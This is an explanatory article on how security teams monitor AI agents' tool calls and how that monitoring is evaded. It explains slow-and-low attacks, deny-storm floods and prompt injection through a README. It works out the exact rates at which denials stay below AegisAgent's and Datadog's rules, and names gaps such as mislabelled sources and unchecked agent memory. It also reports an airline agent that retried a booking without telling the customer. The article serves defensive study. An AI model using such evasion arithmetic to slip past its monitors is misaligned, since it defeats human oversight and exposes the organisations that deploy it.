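# Slow attacks and floods of denials: how the security monitoring of AI agents is evaded, and how it responds

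## How AI agents are monitored, and two ways to defeat the monitoring

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a shell, a database or an email service. Companies use agents to fix code, answer customers and look after servers. A tool that can read a database can often delete it too, so security teams monitor how agents use their tools. Their methods come mostly from intrusion detection, which searches computer and network activity for signs of attack. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), written for the US standards institute NIST, describes that field. NIST drafted a revision in 2012 but never finalized it. As in intrusion detection, an attacker can act too slowly to set off an alarm, or can set off so many alarms that nobody notices the one that matters.

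### From a tool call to an alert

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop in which the model plans, picks a tool, runs it, takes in the result and repeats these steps until it reaches the goal, runs out of budget or refuses. Suppose a software company's agent reads a bug report, writes a fix and tries to merge it into the company's main code. To attempt the merge, the model makes a tool call, which is a single request to use a tool, with arguments that specify the repository and the change.

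The call goes through a gateway before it can reach the repository. The gateway is a program between the agent and its tools that allows each call, denies it, or holds it, which makes the agent wait until a person approves. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions such controls check, lists several such products, including Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which applies fixed policy rules to every tool call.

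A gateway can only check the calls that pass through it. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for such systems, the agent connects to the gateway instead of the tools, so if the gateway is down, calls fail rather than going through unchecked. But the design doesn't cover tools that nobody has routed through the gateway, and without a view of the agent's reasoning, the gateway may lack the signals to tell a good call from a bad one. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) distinguishes monitors that only observe calls from those that sit between the agent and its tools, and only the second kind can block a call.

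The gateway records an event for every decision it makes. A denial is the record of a tool call that the gateway refused. In AegisAgent's *Agent SOC System Design* (2026), the plan for a product that monitors AI agents, an event includes the agent, the tool, the action, whether the action changes anything, how sensitive the data are, whether they leave the company, where the text that prompted the action came from, and what the gateway decided. The event holds the call's arguments only as a hash, a kind of fingerprint, which keeps secrets out of the logs. Every later rule therefore has to work from labels, so a rule about sensitive data won't match a customer list that somebody has labelled as ordinary internal data.

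The event then goes to the detection rules, usually after the agent has its answer. AegisAgent's gateway has less than 75 milliseconds to decide, so the designers moved detection to a separate step after the gateway's decision. The gateway can stop a single bad call before it runs, but by the time the rules find a bad pattern of calls, some of those calls may have already run.

When events match a rule, the monitoring system raises an alert with a severity level and sends it to a console, a chat channel or a pager. Cloud providers have begun to build this kind of monitoring into their platforms. For example, Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a service that watches agents on the company's platform and issues a "finding" in near-real time when it detects a possible attack. Alerts typically go to an analyst in a security operations centre, the team that receives,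 sorts and investigates them. The analyst looks at the events behind the alert and then dismisses it, investigates further or freezes the agent.

An alert does not prove an attack. Brömme (2026), in *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, distinguishes between an event, the record of it and the finding a monitor draws from that record. An event can go unrecorded, and odd behaviour may not be malicious. Brömme offers this as a concept and has not tested a system built on it, but analysts with a full queue of alerts have to make the same distinctions quickly.

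### What the rules look for

Detection rules differ in how many events they need before they fire. An atomic rule fires on a single event, such as an agent's attempt to change a live system when the event's label links that attempt to text from an unknown outsider.

A sequence rule fires when certain events happen in a particular order within a set time, such as when an agent opens a confidential file and then sends something to an address outside the company. Agents routinely do both for good reasons, and only the order and closeness in time make the pair worth investigating.

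A frequency rule fires when the number of similar events within a given time reaches a threshold, for example when an agent receives a dozen denials in a few minutes.

None of this is specific to AI. Graylog's *Sigma Rules*, a manual page for a log-analysis product, gives the example of a user who disables the antivirus and then downloads a program to illustrate a sequence, and ten failed logins from one network address to illustrate a count. Elastic's *Event correlation (EQL) rules*, from another maker of such software, tells customers to use a plain query if one event is enough and a threshold rule if they only need to count events. AegisAgent has rules for single events, sequences and counts.

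A frequency rule has three settings: a threshold, a window and a correlation key. For example, a rule might fire when the same agent collects ten denials in ten minutes. The threshold is ten denials. The window, the time over which the rule counts or joins events, is ten minutes. The correlation key, the field that events must share to be counted together, is the agent's identity. Sequence rules also have a window and a key. Without the key, one agent's file access and another agent's email would look like a single theft.

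Each setting leaves something out. An agent with nine denials every ten minutes never trips the rule, even though it collects 1,296 in a day, because the rule limits the rate of denials but not their total. Two agents with seven denials each don't trip it either, because the key keeps their counts separate. A company-wide key would add those counts together, but it would also include the denials of every other agent in the company.

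### Staying below the threshold, or burying the alert

*Threat Model (June 2026 reset)* (Kumar, 2026) lists ways to attack AegisAgent and puts both methods of evasion in one entry. Kumar rates the likelihood as high and the impact as medium before any countermeasures. Kumar still rates the risk as medium after countermeasures, because slow attacks are "a structurally hard problem for any threshold-based detector". These ratings are a developer's own judgement of a product, not a measurement, but developers have little reason to overstate the remaining risk.

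A slow-and-low attack spreads out its events to stay below every threshold. Some of these attacks produce denials, but too few at a time to trigger a rule. Others produce none, because the gateway would allow each step individually and the harm comes from the steps combined. Those are worse for the defender because a rule that counts denials can't detect them, and a sequence rule won't connect the first step to the next if the next comes after the time window has closed.

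The second method uses a deny storm, which is a burst of denials from one agent in a short time. A deny storm becomes deny-storm cover when someone causes it on purpose so that analysts overlook a real attack happening at the same time. None of the attempts in the storm has to succeed, because their purpose is to use up the analysts' time and patience. People pay less attention to alerts once most of them have proved harmless, a decline known as alert fatigue.

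Suppose the invented rule restarts its count after each alert, and a flooder causes 1,000 denials in one burst. At a threshold of ten, the burst produces 100 alerts. If the security team lowers the threshold to two to catch slow attacks, an agent can cause only one denial per ten minutes without triggering an alert, or 144 a day instead of 1,296. But the same burst now produces 500 alerts. If the team raises the threshold to reduce its analysts' workload, a slow attacker can again cause more denials undetected.

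The window has the same problem, because a longer one catches slower attacks but also gives harmless denials more time to add up to the threshold. Network defenders faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Safari Books Online's *IDS Strategy*, an extract from a handbook on the intrusion detector Snort, warns that a threshold low enough to catch slow network scans can produce so many false alarms that the detector becomes unusable.

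One way to ease this dilemma is grouping, in which software joins repeated alerts into one incident but keeps every event, so that 500 alerts become one item in the queue. Grouping helps a good deal against a flood without making a slow attack harder to catch, provided somebody still looks inside the group. A flood is also about the most visible thing an agent can do, so it hides an attack only if analysts treat it as the whole incident or as a malfunction.

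### A hijacked agent, a stolen credential or a fault

They have good reason to consider a malfunction, because a suspicious event can come from an outside attacker who has hijacked the agent, a thief using the agent's credential, or an agent that has gone wrong on its own.

Attackers hijack an agent through the text it reads. In Dehghantanha's example, a user asks a coding agent to find popular software projects and set one up. An attacker has added a line to the project's README file telling the AI to download and run a program. The agent reads the file as part of the job, the line ends up among its instructions, and the agent may run the program. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, assumes the worst case, in which the attacker chooses all of the agent's tool calls and their arguments after a successful injection.

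An attacker with a stolen credential doesn't need to trick the model. Agents identify themselves with a token, a piece of data that works like a key card, and anyone who holds it can make calls in the agent's name. Narasimha considers an intruder who bypasses the gateway and uses a stolen token directly on the interface of Kubernetes, the system that runs programs across a company's servers, and recommends a second set of checks there. Without those checks, the gateway's events may show no trace of the theft.

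The faulty agent has no attacker behind it. Narasimha uses the term "benign failure" for cases where the model makes an error or gets caught in a loop and does something harmful or forbidden. *NOMOS* (2026), a study of gates that enforce written company policies, describes one case. An airline customer confirmed a booking, but the booking call failed because of a badly formatted field. The agent tried again without telling the customer. The policy requires a confirmation immediately before each booking, and the first attempt had used it up. The gate therefore blocked the second attempt, which appears in the log as an attempt to spend a customer's money without permission.

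Faults like this are common. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested agents on a customer-service benchmark with a policy checker switched on. The checker denied 93 calls in 600 airline runs and 153 calls in 1,368 retail runs, and about one run in ten contained at least one denial. The benchmark simulates customers and includes no intruders. The agent was most often denied because it had skipped a check or had not obtained the customer's consent.

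Agents also tend to repeat a call after a refusal. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which tested another checker on five models, found that the small model Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions, or 1.9 attempts per action. When refusals included an explanation of what was missing, this fell to 1.4. Over all five models, the explanations cut blocked calls from 983 to 719, which helps but leaves almost three quarters of them. At 1.9 attempts per action, two blocked actions produce about four denials, so a threshold of two or three, which looked attractive against slow attacks, would go off at many ordinary mistakes.

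The harmless denials therefore hide the others, because the first refused call from a hijacked agent or a thief carries the same agent identity and verdict as one from an agent that made a mistake. *Environment Steering* (2026), which proposes a way to steer agents back after a refusal, treats a violation as a sign that either the agent is unaware of its mistake or an attack has diverted it. In both cases, the proposed system returns the reason for the refusal and lets the agent correct the call. This may well rescue the task, even after an injection, but it doesn't show an analyst which of the two happened.

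Over time, agents' faults also change the monitoring. A team whose agents misfire every day will raise its thresholds to get fewer alerts, making it easier for a slow attacker to stay below them. The team also learns that a burst of denials is usually a bug, so it may dismiss a deliberate flood. Assuming a bug is nearly always correct because the base rate, meaning the share of all events that are malicious, is so low.

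### How agents differ from human users

Many rules of this kind date from a time when the user was a person. A person who reads "access denied" may try once more and then ask a colleague, but an agent can repeat the call within seconds. An agent also makes many calls even in a routine task, so both its legitimate work and its mistakes reach the count that triggers an alert sooner. Narasimha lists runaway loops among the threats, such as an agent that keeps restarting the same program because it treats each restart as the fix.

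Another difference is that a hijacked agent has already logged in with valid credentials. Failed logins have long been a useful sign of an intruder because an outsider has to guess a password, but an attacker who hijacks an agent doesn't. The agent's permissions also cover much of what the attacker wants.

AegisAgent's design allows for 10 to 100 agents at a small company and 1,000 to more than 10,000 at a large one. Suppose 1,000 agents each do 20 tasks a day, and one task in ten contains a denial, as in the customer-service runs. Analysts would then face 2,000 tasks with denials every day, though real rates will depend on the work and on how strict the policy is. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 167 hours a day. No team will do that, so it has to use thresholds to select which denials a person sees.

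## AegisAgent: rules for single events, sequences and repeated denials

AegisAgent is an open-source gateway with a monitoring layer, and its developer has published its thresholds. AegisAgent's *In-Depth Technical Design (June 2026 reset)* (2026) names Lavkush Kumar as the founder, and the project is largely his work. The design sets speed targets, such as an alert within two seconds of the event in 95% of cases, but there are no known measurements of how many attacks the rules catch. Kumar plans to test whether the rules still fire during simulated slow attacks and deny storms, though passing would only show that the code works against attacks he thought of himself.

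Kumar's threat model lists seven ways to attack the monitoring layer. Slow attacks and deny storms share one entry, the only one whose risk Kumar still rates above low after countermeasures. The main countermeasure is to have several rules of different types check the same events, so an attacker who stays below one rule's threshold may still trigger another rule.

### A change prompted by a stranger

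An atomic rule in AegisAgent's design fires when an agent tries to change something because of text from an untrusted or suspicious source. The gateway gives every source one of six trust labels. For example, a public GitHub issue is untrusted external content, while a comment from a logged-in customer is semi-trusted. If a semi-trusted comment prompts a change, the gateway holds the change until a person approves it.

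The gateway refuses the call before the rule fires. The rule then raises an alert, rated 12 on a 15-point severity scale, and sends a request to freeze the agent so that its next calls fail too. A single event triggers the rule, so the attacker gains nothing by spreading the attempts out.

Waiting doesn't help an attacker much either, because the label has no time limit. A run (one execution of an agent's task) carries the lowest trust level of anything the agent has read during it. If an agent reads a stranger's bug report in the morning and tries to change a live server that afternoon in the same run, the rule still fires. AegisAgent's sequence and frequency rules, by contrast, count only events within a time window.

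Kumar concedes that the rule won't help if the gateway labels a malicious source as trusted at the start. AegisAgent also has no check yet on text that an agent saves to its memory and reads again later, and Kumar rates that remaining risk as high. A smaller gap concerns content of unknown origin. The gateway refuses changes prompted by such content, but the atomic rule covers only untrusted and suspicious content, so these denials raise no alert until enough of them add up.

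A bigger gap is that the default policy allows calls that change nothing, so a hijacked agent can read anything its permissions cover without triggering a denial.

### A sensitive read, then a message to the outside

The sequence rule is designed to fire when an agent reads sensitive data and then writes to an external destination within 300 seconds in the same run, even if the gateway allowed both steps. It targets attacks like one that the security firm Invariant Labs disclosed, in which a malicious GitHub issue led an agent to copy data from a private repository into a public one.

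The rule in the code is different. According to AegisAgent's *Runbook* for data exfiltration, the window is 120 seconds, and the two calls have to come from the same agent but not from the same run. The code searches each action's name for fragments such as "read", "get" or "cat", and then for fragments such as "send", "post" or "upload". It doesn't check how sensitive the data are or where they go. The design's list of unfinished work includes adding sensitivity and destination labels to this detection, so the name search is probably a stopgap.

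The name search will make mistakes in both directions. An action called "send_notification" contains "send", but it also contains "cat", in the middle of "notification", so the rule, taken literally, could treat two notifications within two minutes as a theft. The rule also misses any action that sends data out under a name with none of the listed fragments. However, the name search still works when somebody has labelled a customer list as ordinary data, a mislabelling that would defeat the rule in the design.

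The shorter window suits such a crude rule, because so many action names match that a longer window would link many unrelated calls. But the rule now misses a message sent three minutes after the read, which the original rule would have caught.

### Rules that count

AegisAgent's *Runbook* for deny storms describes a frequency rule that fires when one agent receives five denials within 60 seconds. The rule fires only once, at the fifth denial, so an unbroken burst of 1,000 denials produces one alert, compared with 100 under the hypothetical rule in the previous section. An attack elsewhere that matches the atomic or sequence rule gets its own alert in the queue, so the analyst has two alerts to review instead of 101.

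However, a deny storm that starts as a harmless retry loop may turn into something worse. According to the runbook, the rule doesn't fire again while the storm lasts, so an analyst who dismissed the first alert as a bug has no new reason to look.

The single alert also doesn't keep a flood of messages out of the chat channel. AegisAgent's *Slack Integration Guide* describes a message for every call that the gateway refuses or holds for approval, plus one for every high-severity alert. The burst of 1,000 denials would therefore create one incident in the console and at least 1,001 messages in Slack. Kumar lists rate limits and grouping for alerts among the countermeasures, which would solve this if they also applied to the messages about individual denials. In the customer-service benchmark, agents collected 246 denials with no attacker present, so the runbook's claim that deny decisions are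 "always high-signal" is hard to believe.

A separate rule covers denials that build up more slowly. When an agent collects five denials within a rolling 60 minutes, the gateway tightens its risk tier, which affects what the agent may do. The runbook treats this as a permissions change, separate from the incidents that analysts investigate, so a slow attacker may lose some access before anyone starts an investigation. A company can change this threshold in its settings, but the numbers for the deny-storm rule are constants in the source code.

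AegisAgent's *Security Model* (2026) mentions a third count, for runaway agents, which fires at ten or more actions within 30 seconds. It includes calls that the gateway allows, so it can catch an agent that copies files in bulk and never gets a denial. It will also fire on an agent whose job requires opening ten files in 30 seconds.

### How many denials never raise an alert

The published numbers are enough to calculate how fast an attacker can act without triggering a frequency rule. Suppose a rule fires when N events fall within a window of length W, and the events arrive at even intervals. The first and Nth events are N−1 intervals apart. If those intervals total more than W, N events never fit into one window, so the rule never fires. An attacker can therefore avoid the rule by keeping a steady rate below (N−1)/W.

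For the deny-storm rule, N is five and W is one minute, so the limit is four denials a minute.

| Rule | Fires at | Limit of the steady rate without firing | Same rate over a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny storm | 5 denials in 60 seconds | 4 a minute | 5,760 denials |
| Risk tier | 5 denials in 60 minutes | 4 an hour | 96 denials |
| Runaway agent | 10 actions in 30 seconds | 9 per 30 seconds | 25,920 actions |

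The risk-tier rule has the same threshold as the deny-storm rule but a window 60 times as long, so it cuts the rate at which denials can go unnoticed by a factor of 60. Suppose an attacker needs 200 refused attempts to find an action that the gateway allows. With only the deny-storm rule, the attacker could make them unnoticed in about 50 minutes, while with both rules it would take about 50 hours. This gives the defender about two more days in which somebody might notice, but the attacker can still make all 200 attempts.

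These limits apply to each agent separately. An attacker who controls 100 agents could cause 9,600 denials a day without setting off either rule.

A team could tighten the slow rule, but ordinary retries would soon set off false alarms. If one task in ten has a blocked action, as assumed earlier, an agent with 20 tasks a day gets about four denials, including retries. That is far below 96, but the denials come in clusters, so a threshold of two an hour could fire about twice a day for each agent, or about 2,000 times a day for a company with 1,000 agents.

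Lengthening the window has the same problem. A rule of five denials in 24 hours would limit the attacker to four a day, but an ordinary agent causes about that many by mistake, so many agents would trigger the rule on a normal day. Whatever threshold and window the team chooses, counting denials can't distinguish an attacker from an ordinary agent if the attacker causes no more of them.

By contrast, a busy agent with 200 tasks in an eight-hour day would trip the existing risk-tier rule through normal work. On the same assumptions, it would collect about 38 denials, or nearly five an hour, and the rule counts denials but ignores the total number of calls. Statistical tests that need no fixed window handle some of these problems better, as work on slow port scans has shown.

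Without field data, nobody can say whether five denials in an hour is a good threshold. AegisAgent's *Operational Design & Community (June 2026 reset)* (2026) tells teams to test a new rule on their own recent events, then let it write to a log before it can trigger any automatic response. A team could learn from this how often its own agents reach the threshold, but much less about missed attacks, because a log rarely shows which events were malicious.

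### One log, four rules

The following invented log shows how the rules work together. Each agent has its own run, and only the coding agent has read anything from an untrusted source. The other denials happen because the agents request unregistered actions, which the gateway refuses by default. The labels for sensitive data and external destinations are correct, and the action names contain the fragments the code searches for. No agent makes ten calls in 30 seconds, so the runaway rule never fires.

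| What happens | Atomic | Sequence | Deny storm | Risk tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar agent tries the same refused update six times in 40 seconds | – | – | Fires at the fifth denial | Fires at the fifth denial |
| A coding agent reads a stranger's bug report and tries once to change a live server | Fires | – | – | – |
| A billing agent reads customer records and emails an outside address 90 seconds later | – | Fires | – | – |
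| A support agent does the same, with a gap of four minutes | – | Fires as designed, not as built | – | – |
| An archive agent does the same, with a gap of 40 minutes | – | – | – | – |
| A hosting agent gets a denial every five minutes for half an hour | – | – | – | Fires at the fifth denial, after 20 minutes |
| A finance agent gets a denial for a different action every 20 minutes, all day | – | – | – | – |

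The calendar agent, which has a harmless bug, sets off two rules, while the finance agent collects twelve times as many denials, 72 in a day, without setting off any. Anyone who read the finance agent's full list of denials would probably want to know why it was trying 72 different things, but no rule triggers a review of that list.

Overlap between the rules helps with the coding agent and the hosting agent, because a system with only the deny-storm rule would miss both. Overlap might also have helped with the archive agent if a stranger's message had prompted it to read the records. The run would still have carried the untrusted label 40 minutes later, so the gateway would have refused the email and the atomic rule would have fired.

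So only a late email in a run that the gateway trusts still goes unnoticed. It could come from a thief with the agent's token, or from an attacker whose text came from a mislabelled source. It could also come from an archive agent that sends records to an outside auditor every Tuesday. With a longer window, all three would be reported.

The sequence rule can't distinguish theft from routine work at shorter gaps either; the billing agent's email, for example, may be an invoice. So the runbook has the analyst check what the agent read, where the data went, and whether untrusted text started the run, which would make an attack more likely.

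### A retry loop or an attacker

According to the runbook, a deny storm usually comes from a misconfigured agent. An attacker looking for an allowed action is a rarer but more urgent cause. Analysts following the runbook list the denied calls and check how much they vary. Repeated denials of the same call suggest a retry loop, while denials across different actions or resources suggest probing.

That is a sensible first check, and it takes only a minute. The calendar agent's denials would immediately look like a bug. But the small model in LEANGUARD's test was denied 141 distinct actions. A model that misunderstands its task can attempt many forbidden actions without an attacker's involvement, so variety alone doesn't prove probing. An attacker could use 1,000 copies of one call as cover just as well, so repetition doesn't prove a bug. The check describes the flood of denials, but the analyst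 still has to look at what else happened at the time.

Under the runbook, if the cause is a bug, the analyst freezes the agent, corrects the code and unfreezes the agent. If it looks like an attack, the analyst revokes the agent's access and replaces its token if the token may have leaked. One of the checks afterwards is that the agent causes no new deny storm within 60 seconds. An attacker who stops for a minute, or carries on at three denials a minute, would pass that check, so watching the agent for a day would be a better test.

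The design and the runbook disagree on the automatic response to a deny storm. In the design, the deny-storm rule throttles the agent (slows it down) and raises a high-severity alert. In the runbook, the agent is frozen. The design's list of available responses includes freezing but not throttling, which may explain the difference. By default, the system only notifies people, and the freeze applies only at the two highest automation levels.

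Throttling would leave the calendar agent slow but working, while a freeze would stop it until somebody had time to investigate. Freezing also gives attackers a new way to shut down a useful agent, by making it collect five denials in a minute. Kumar lists false freezes as a separate threat and rates their likelihood as low.

The notify-only default avoids this but leaves the agent running until somebody acts on the message. After a sensitive read and an external write, the runbook recommends freezing the agent before investigating. Because the rule triggers only after the write has happened, even an immediate freeze can only prevent later writes.

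### What Datadog and Google offer

Larger companies sell similar rules. Datadog, which makes monitoring software, sells AI Guard, which checks the prompts and tool calls of agents. Datadog's *Triage and Investigate AI Guard Signals* explains how customers write their own threshold rules and gives the example of more than five denials in ten minutes. Such a rule fires at the sixth denial, so its limit is five denials per ten minutes, or 720 a day, which is between the limits of AegisAgent's two denial rules. Customers can also have the software update an existing alert when more events arrive. This limits the number of alerts during a flood and, unlike a rule that fires only once, keeps the alert current.

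Datadog also offers rules without a fixed threshold. In *MCP security risks*, Mooney describes rules for servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools and data. These rules compare the number of tool calls with the server's usual level and report unusual spikes. Mooney suggests the same method for unauthorized and failed calls. The method solves the problem of the busy agent, whose 38 denials a day would be part of its usual level. It is less useful against a slow attack, which doesn't produce a spike.

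Mooney combines alerts to get stronger evidence, for example when a surge of tool calls comes just before tool queries with unusual content. This is a sequence rule built from other rules' alerts instead of single events. Mooney also recommends suppression lists that let rules for abnormal tool use ignore servers in test environments. This reduces noise, but it also suppresses alerts about attacks that begin there. AI Guard can instead lower the severity of alerts from test environments, which seems safer because the alerts still exist.

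Superagent, a smaller product, lets customers write rules that each cover either a single event or an ordered sequence. It has no rule type for counts. By default, its rules only monitor and don't block.

Most of the detectors that Google Cloud lists for agents on its platform respond to a single event, such as the launch of a known malicious program. Several cover data theft, including one that issues a high-severity alert when an agent exports a live database to storage outside the company. AegisAgent's sequence rule requires a read and a write close together, but the export alone triggers Google's detector, so an attacker can't avoid it by waiting. It works because Google runs both the database and the storage and can tell who owns them. Catching the same records in an email would require a different detector.

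Google also has a detector for repeated denials, still in preview and rated as medium severity. It reports an agent's identity that repeatedly gets "permission denied" errors while attempting changes "across multiple methods and services". Google's rule therefore includes the check for variety that analysts make when they follow AegisAgent's runbook. The calendar agent shouldn't trigger the rule, because it repeats a single call, but the finance agent might.

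That depends on how many denials the detector needs and over what period, and Google's overview gives neither number. Withholding them makes it harder for an attacker to stay just below the threshold, but it also prevents customers from working out how slow an attack would have to be to go unnoticed, which anyone can do for AegisAgent.

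## Slow port scans: detecting an attack spread over time

The slow network scans that the Snort handbook mentions are searches for open ports. A port is a numbered entry point on a computer, and programs such as web and mail servers each answer on their own port. In a port scan, an attacker who doesn't know which computers run such programs tries one address after another and notes which ones answer. The scan itself does no harm, but it often comes before a break-in. In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) describe a site that blocks scanners automatically. Its operators reported that attackers usually got into a local computer within hours when the blocking failed, compared with days to weeks when it was working.

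Early scan detectors counted how many addresses a source contacted within a set time. The Network Security Monitor of 1990 reported any source that connected to more than 15 different local addresses within a time window. Snort's default settings in 2004 reported any source that contacted five addresses within 60 seconds. AegisAgent's 2026 deny-storm rule uses the same count and time window as Snort. It is also weak against slow attacks, a problem that Jung and colleagues point out in the early rules. In their data, a threshold low enough to catch most of the scanners would also have caught many hosts that nobody had reason to suspect.

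### Keeping rare events for weeks

Staniford, Hoagland and McAlerney, who published their work on stealthy scans in 2000 and 2002, built a system called SPICE that doesn't rely on a short time window. Jung and colleagues describe it as scoring each packet (a small unit of network traffic) by how unusual its combination of addresses and ports is. A visit to the public web server would score low, and a connection to an unused address on an odd port would score high. SPICE collects packets for days or weeks and then looks for groups that belong together, even if they came from several sources. It finds these groups with simulated annealing, a search method that tries many arrangements and gradually settles on a good one.

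This works on scans that no short window can catch, but it takes a lot of computing. Spade, a plug-in for Snort, came out of the same project. *Re: Detecting slow portscans with snort* (Kettler, 2005), a post to a mailing list for Snort users, called Spade the only scan detector with decent success against scans slower than one probe a day. The plug-in had also fallen into disrepair, which would limit what it could catch, and someone had only recently taken an interest in maintaining it. The post reports one user's experience and gives no counts to support it.

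### A test without a clock

Jung and colleagues found a simpler method. A scanner doesn't know which addresses are in use, so most of its connections fail, while an ordinary visitor usually connects to a server that exists. Their test therefore depends on whether connections succeed, regardless of how fast they come. It applies sequential hypothesis testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

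The test keeps a likelihood ratio for each remote host. This is the probability of the host's connection results so far if it is a scanner, divided by their probability if it is benign. The ratio starts at 1, and only the host's first connection to each address changes it. Suppose a benign host's connections succeed 80% of the time and a scanner's 20% of the time. A failure is then four times as likely from a scanner as from a benign host, so each failure multiplies the ratio by 4 and each success divides it by 4.

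The test ends when the ratio crosses an upper bound, which classifies the host as a scanner, or a lower bound, which classifies it as benign. Suppose the defenders want to detect 99% of scanners and accept false alarms on 1% of benign hosts. If the upper bound is B, a scanner is at least B times as likely as a benign host to produce any given series of results that ends there. Across all such series, the chance of detecting a scanner is therefore at least B times the chance of a false alarm. So B can be at most 0.99/0.01, or 99, and Wald's rule is to use exactly that. The same reasoning gives 0.01/0.99, or 1/99, for the lower bound.

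The ratio is 4 after one failure, 16 after two, 64 after three and 256 after four, which is above the threshold of 99. The calculation doesn't include time, so four failures in a row cross the threshold whether they come a second or a month apart. A success in between cancels one failure. For a scanner that succeeds 20% of the time, Wald's formula gives an average of 5.4 connections before a decision.

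The success rates don't affect the bounds, but they greatly affect speed. If scanners succeeded 40% of the time, the average would rise from 5.4 to 11.8 connections.

### Results at two laboratories

Jung and colleagues tested the method on one day of connection logs from each of two research institutes. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBL) had about 6,000 computers spread over about 132,000 addresses, and the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) had about 200 on 512 addresses. They compared the method with Snort and Bro. Both sites used Bro, which reported a host after it had tried 20 different addresses.

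| | Sequential test | Bro | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely scanners found at LBL, out of 813 | 780 | 121 | 91 |
| False alarms at LBL, among 2,811 benign hosts | 30 | 0 | 57 |
| Average addresses contacted before detection at LBL | 4.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |
| Likely scanners found at ICSI, out of 243 | 241 | 7 | 7 |
| False alarms at ICSI, among 96 benign hosts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 780 is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody knew for certain which hosts were scanners, so the researchers added to Bro's list the hosts whose connections had failed at least 80% of the time. The method they were testing also detects failed connections, so the argument is nearly circular, as they admit. Their comparison with Bro's own list is more convincing. The sequential test found all 121 scanners on it, after an average of four addresses instead of 21.

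At LBL, 1.1% of benign hosts were falsely flagged, close to the 1% set in the design. All but one of these hosts were web crawlers or proxies (computers that pass on other people's traffic). A crawler does scan a site, so whether flagging one is an error depends partly on policy.

The logs covered only 24 hours, so they are limited evidence about slow scans. The test missed 11 computers infected with worms because they had contacted at most five addresses by the end of the log. With more data, the test might have detected them, since the ratio doesn't expire. But the study didn't follow any scan over several weeks, and in that time an address can be reassigned or a server can shut down.

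In *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Alsaleh and van Oorschot returned to the method because computers and services in many newer networks come and go. A legitimate user who tries to reach a server that has shut down causes a failed connection, just as a scanner does.

### From failed connections to denied tool calls

To apply the test to AI agents, a security team would replace the remote host with the agent's identity, the connection to a new address with the first attempt at a new action, and the failed connection with a denial. This would fix two mistakes of the frequency rules in the previous section. The calendar agent's six attempts at the same refused update would count as one failure. The finance agent, which got a denial for a different action every 20 minutes, would reach the bound at its fourth denial, an hour after the first, if it made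 no other calls.

In practice a hijacked agent would make other calls, and this is where it starts to differ from a port scanner. Alsaleh and van Oorschot argue that the test is hard to evade because scanners are looking for hosts that respond, so they can't avoid the ones that don't. But a hijacked agent already has a list of tools and valid permissions for most of them.

Suppose the gateway allows 98% of a normal agent's distinct actions and 95% of a hijacked agent's. Each denial then multiplies the ratio by 2.5, while each allowed action lowers it by about 3%. By Wald's formula, the test would need about 280 distinct actions on average, compared with 5.4 connections for the scanner, and many agents don't have that many distinct actions to take.

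If an attack needs no forbidden action, it counts in the test as evidence that the agent is benign. The archive agent that reads customer records and emails them out 40 minutes later gets no denials, so every step of the theft moves the ratio toward a benign verdict. Jung and colleagues concede that a scanner could deliberately produce a similar effect by mixing in connections to servers it knows, but a hijacked agent produces it just by doing its ordinary work.

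A monitor can also mistake a faulty agent for a scanner. The small model in LEANGUARD's test could easily look like one, because it had blocked calls for 141 distinct actions. So could an agent that has just lost permissions, because it will start to fail at actions that worked the day before.

Some agent monitors measure their detection window in calls instead of time. *ChainWatch* (2026), a design for detecting multi-step attacks, looks at the last ten calls because documented attacks took between four and seven. A long pause doesn't push earlier calls out of the window, but ten ordinary calls do, and a busy agent may make that many in less than a minute.

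### CUSUM: a running sum that starts again

The sequential test also assumes that a host is either a scanner or benign from the start, and it stops checking a host after reaching a verdict. But an agent may work properly for months before somebody hijacks it. If the test kept running instead of stopping at a verdict, those months of allowed calls would push the ratio so low that an attack would take a long time to bring it back to 1.

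CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, removes this head start. It uses the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that evidence adds up instead of multiplying, and it never lets the sum fall below zero:

new sum = max(0, old sum + new evidence)

The monitor raises an alert when the sum reaches a threshold. Good behaviour can lower the sum to zero but no further, so an agent can't build up credit for later. *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) traces the method to a 1954 paper by Page. Moustakides later proved that, if the defender knows the normal and changed behaviour exactly, no other rule with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter average delay in the worst case.

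When the two behaviours are very different, CUSUM is fast. *SweepSketch* (2026) uses it against carpet-bombing, in which an attacker floods many addresses in a network at once. A suspicious packet adds 38 points to a score, a normal one subtracts 26, and the alert threshold is 74, so two suspicious packets in a row trigger an alert.

Denials give much weaker evidence. Suppose an agent normally averages two a day, independently of each other, and the team wants to detect a rise to three. The evidence from one day is then 0.405 (the logarithm of 3/2) times the number of denials, minus 1 (the difference between the two rates). Two denials in a day lower the sum by 0.19, three raise it by 0.22, and five raise it by 1.03. The sum therefore keeps dropping back to zero in normal times, but climbs by an average of 0.22 a day during the attack.

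### How long a slow attack can last

A common approximation for the detection delay is

delay ≈ log(mean time between false alarms) / information per day

with the natural logarithm. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the formula to errors in a language model's output, explains it as a budget. Fewer false alarms require more evidence before an alert, and each observation supplies a fixed average amount of it.

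If an agent's denials rise from two a day to three, the information, which is the detection score's average daily climb, is 3 × log(1.5) − 1, or 0.216. If the team accepts one false alarm per 1,000 days for each agent, the alarm threshold is log(1,000), or 6.9, and the detection delay is about 6.9/0.216, or 32 days. If the attacker raises the rate by only 0.2 denials a day, to 2.2, the information falls to 0.0097 and the delay rises to about 710 days.

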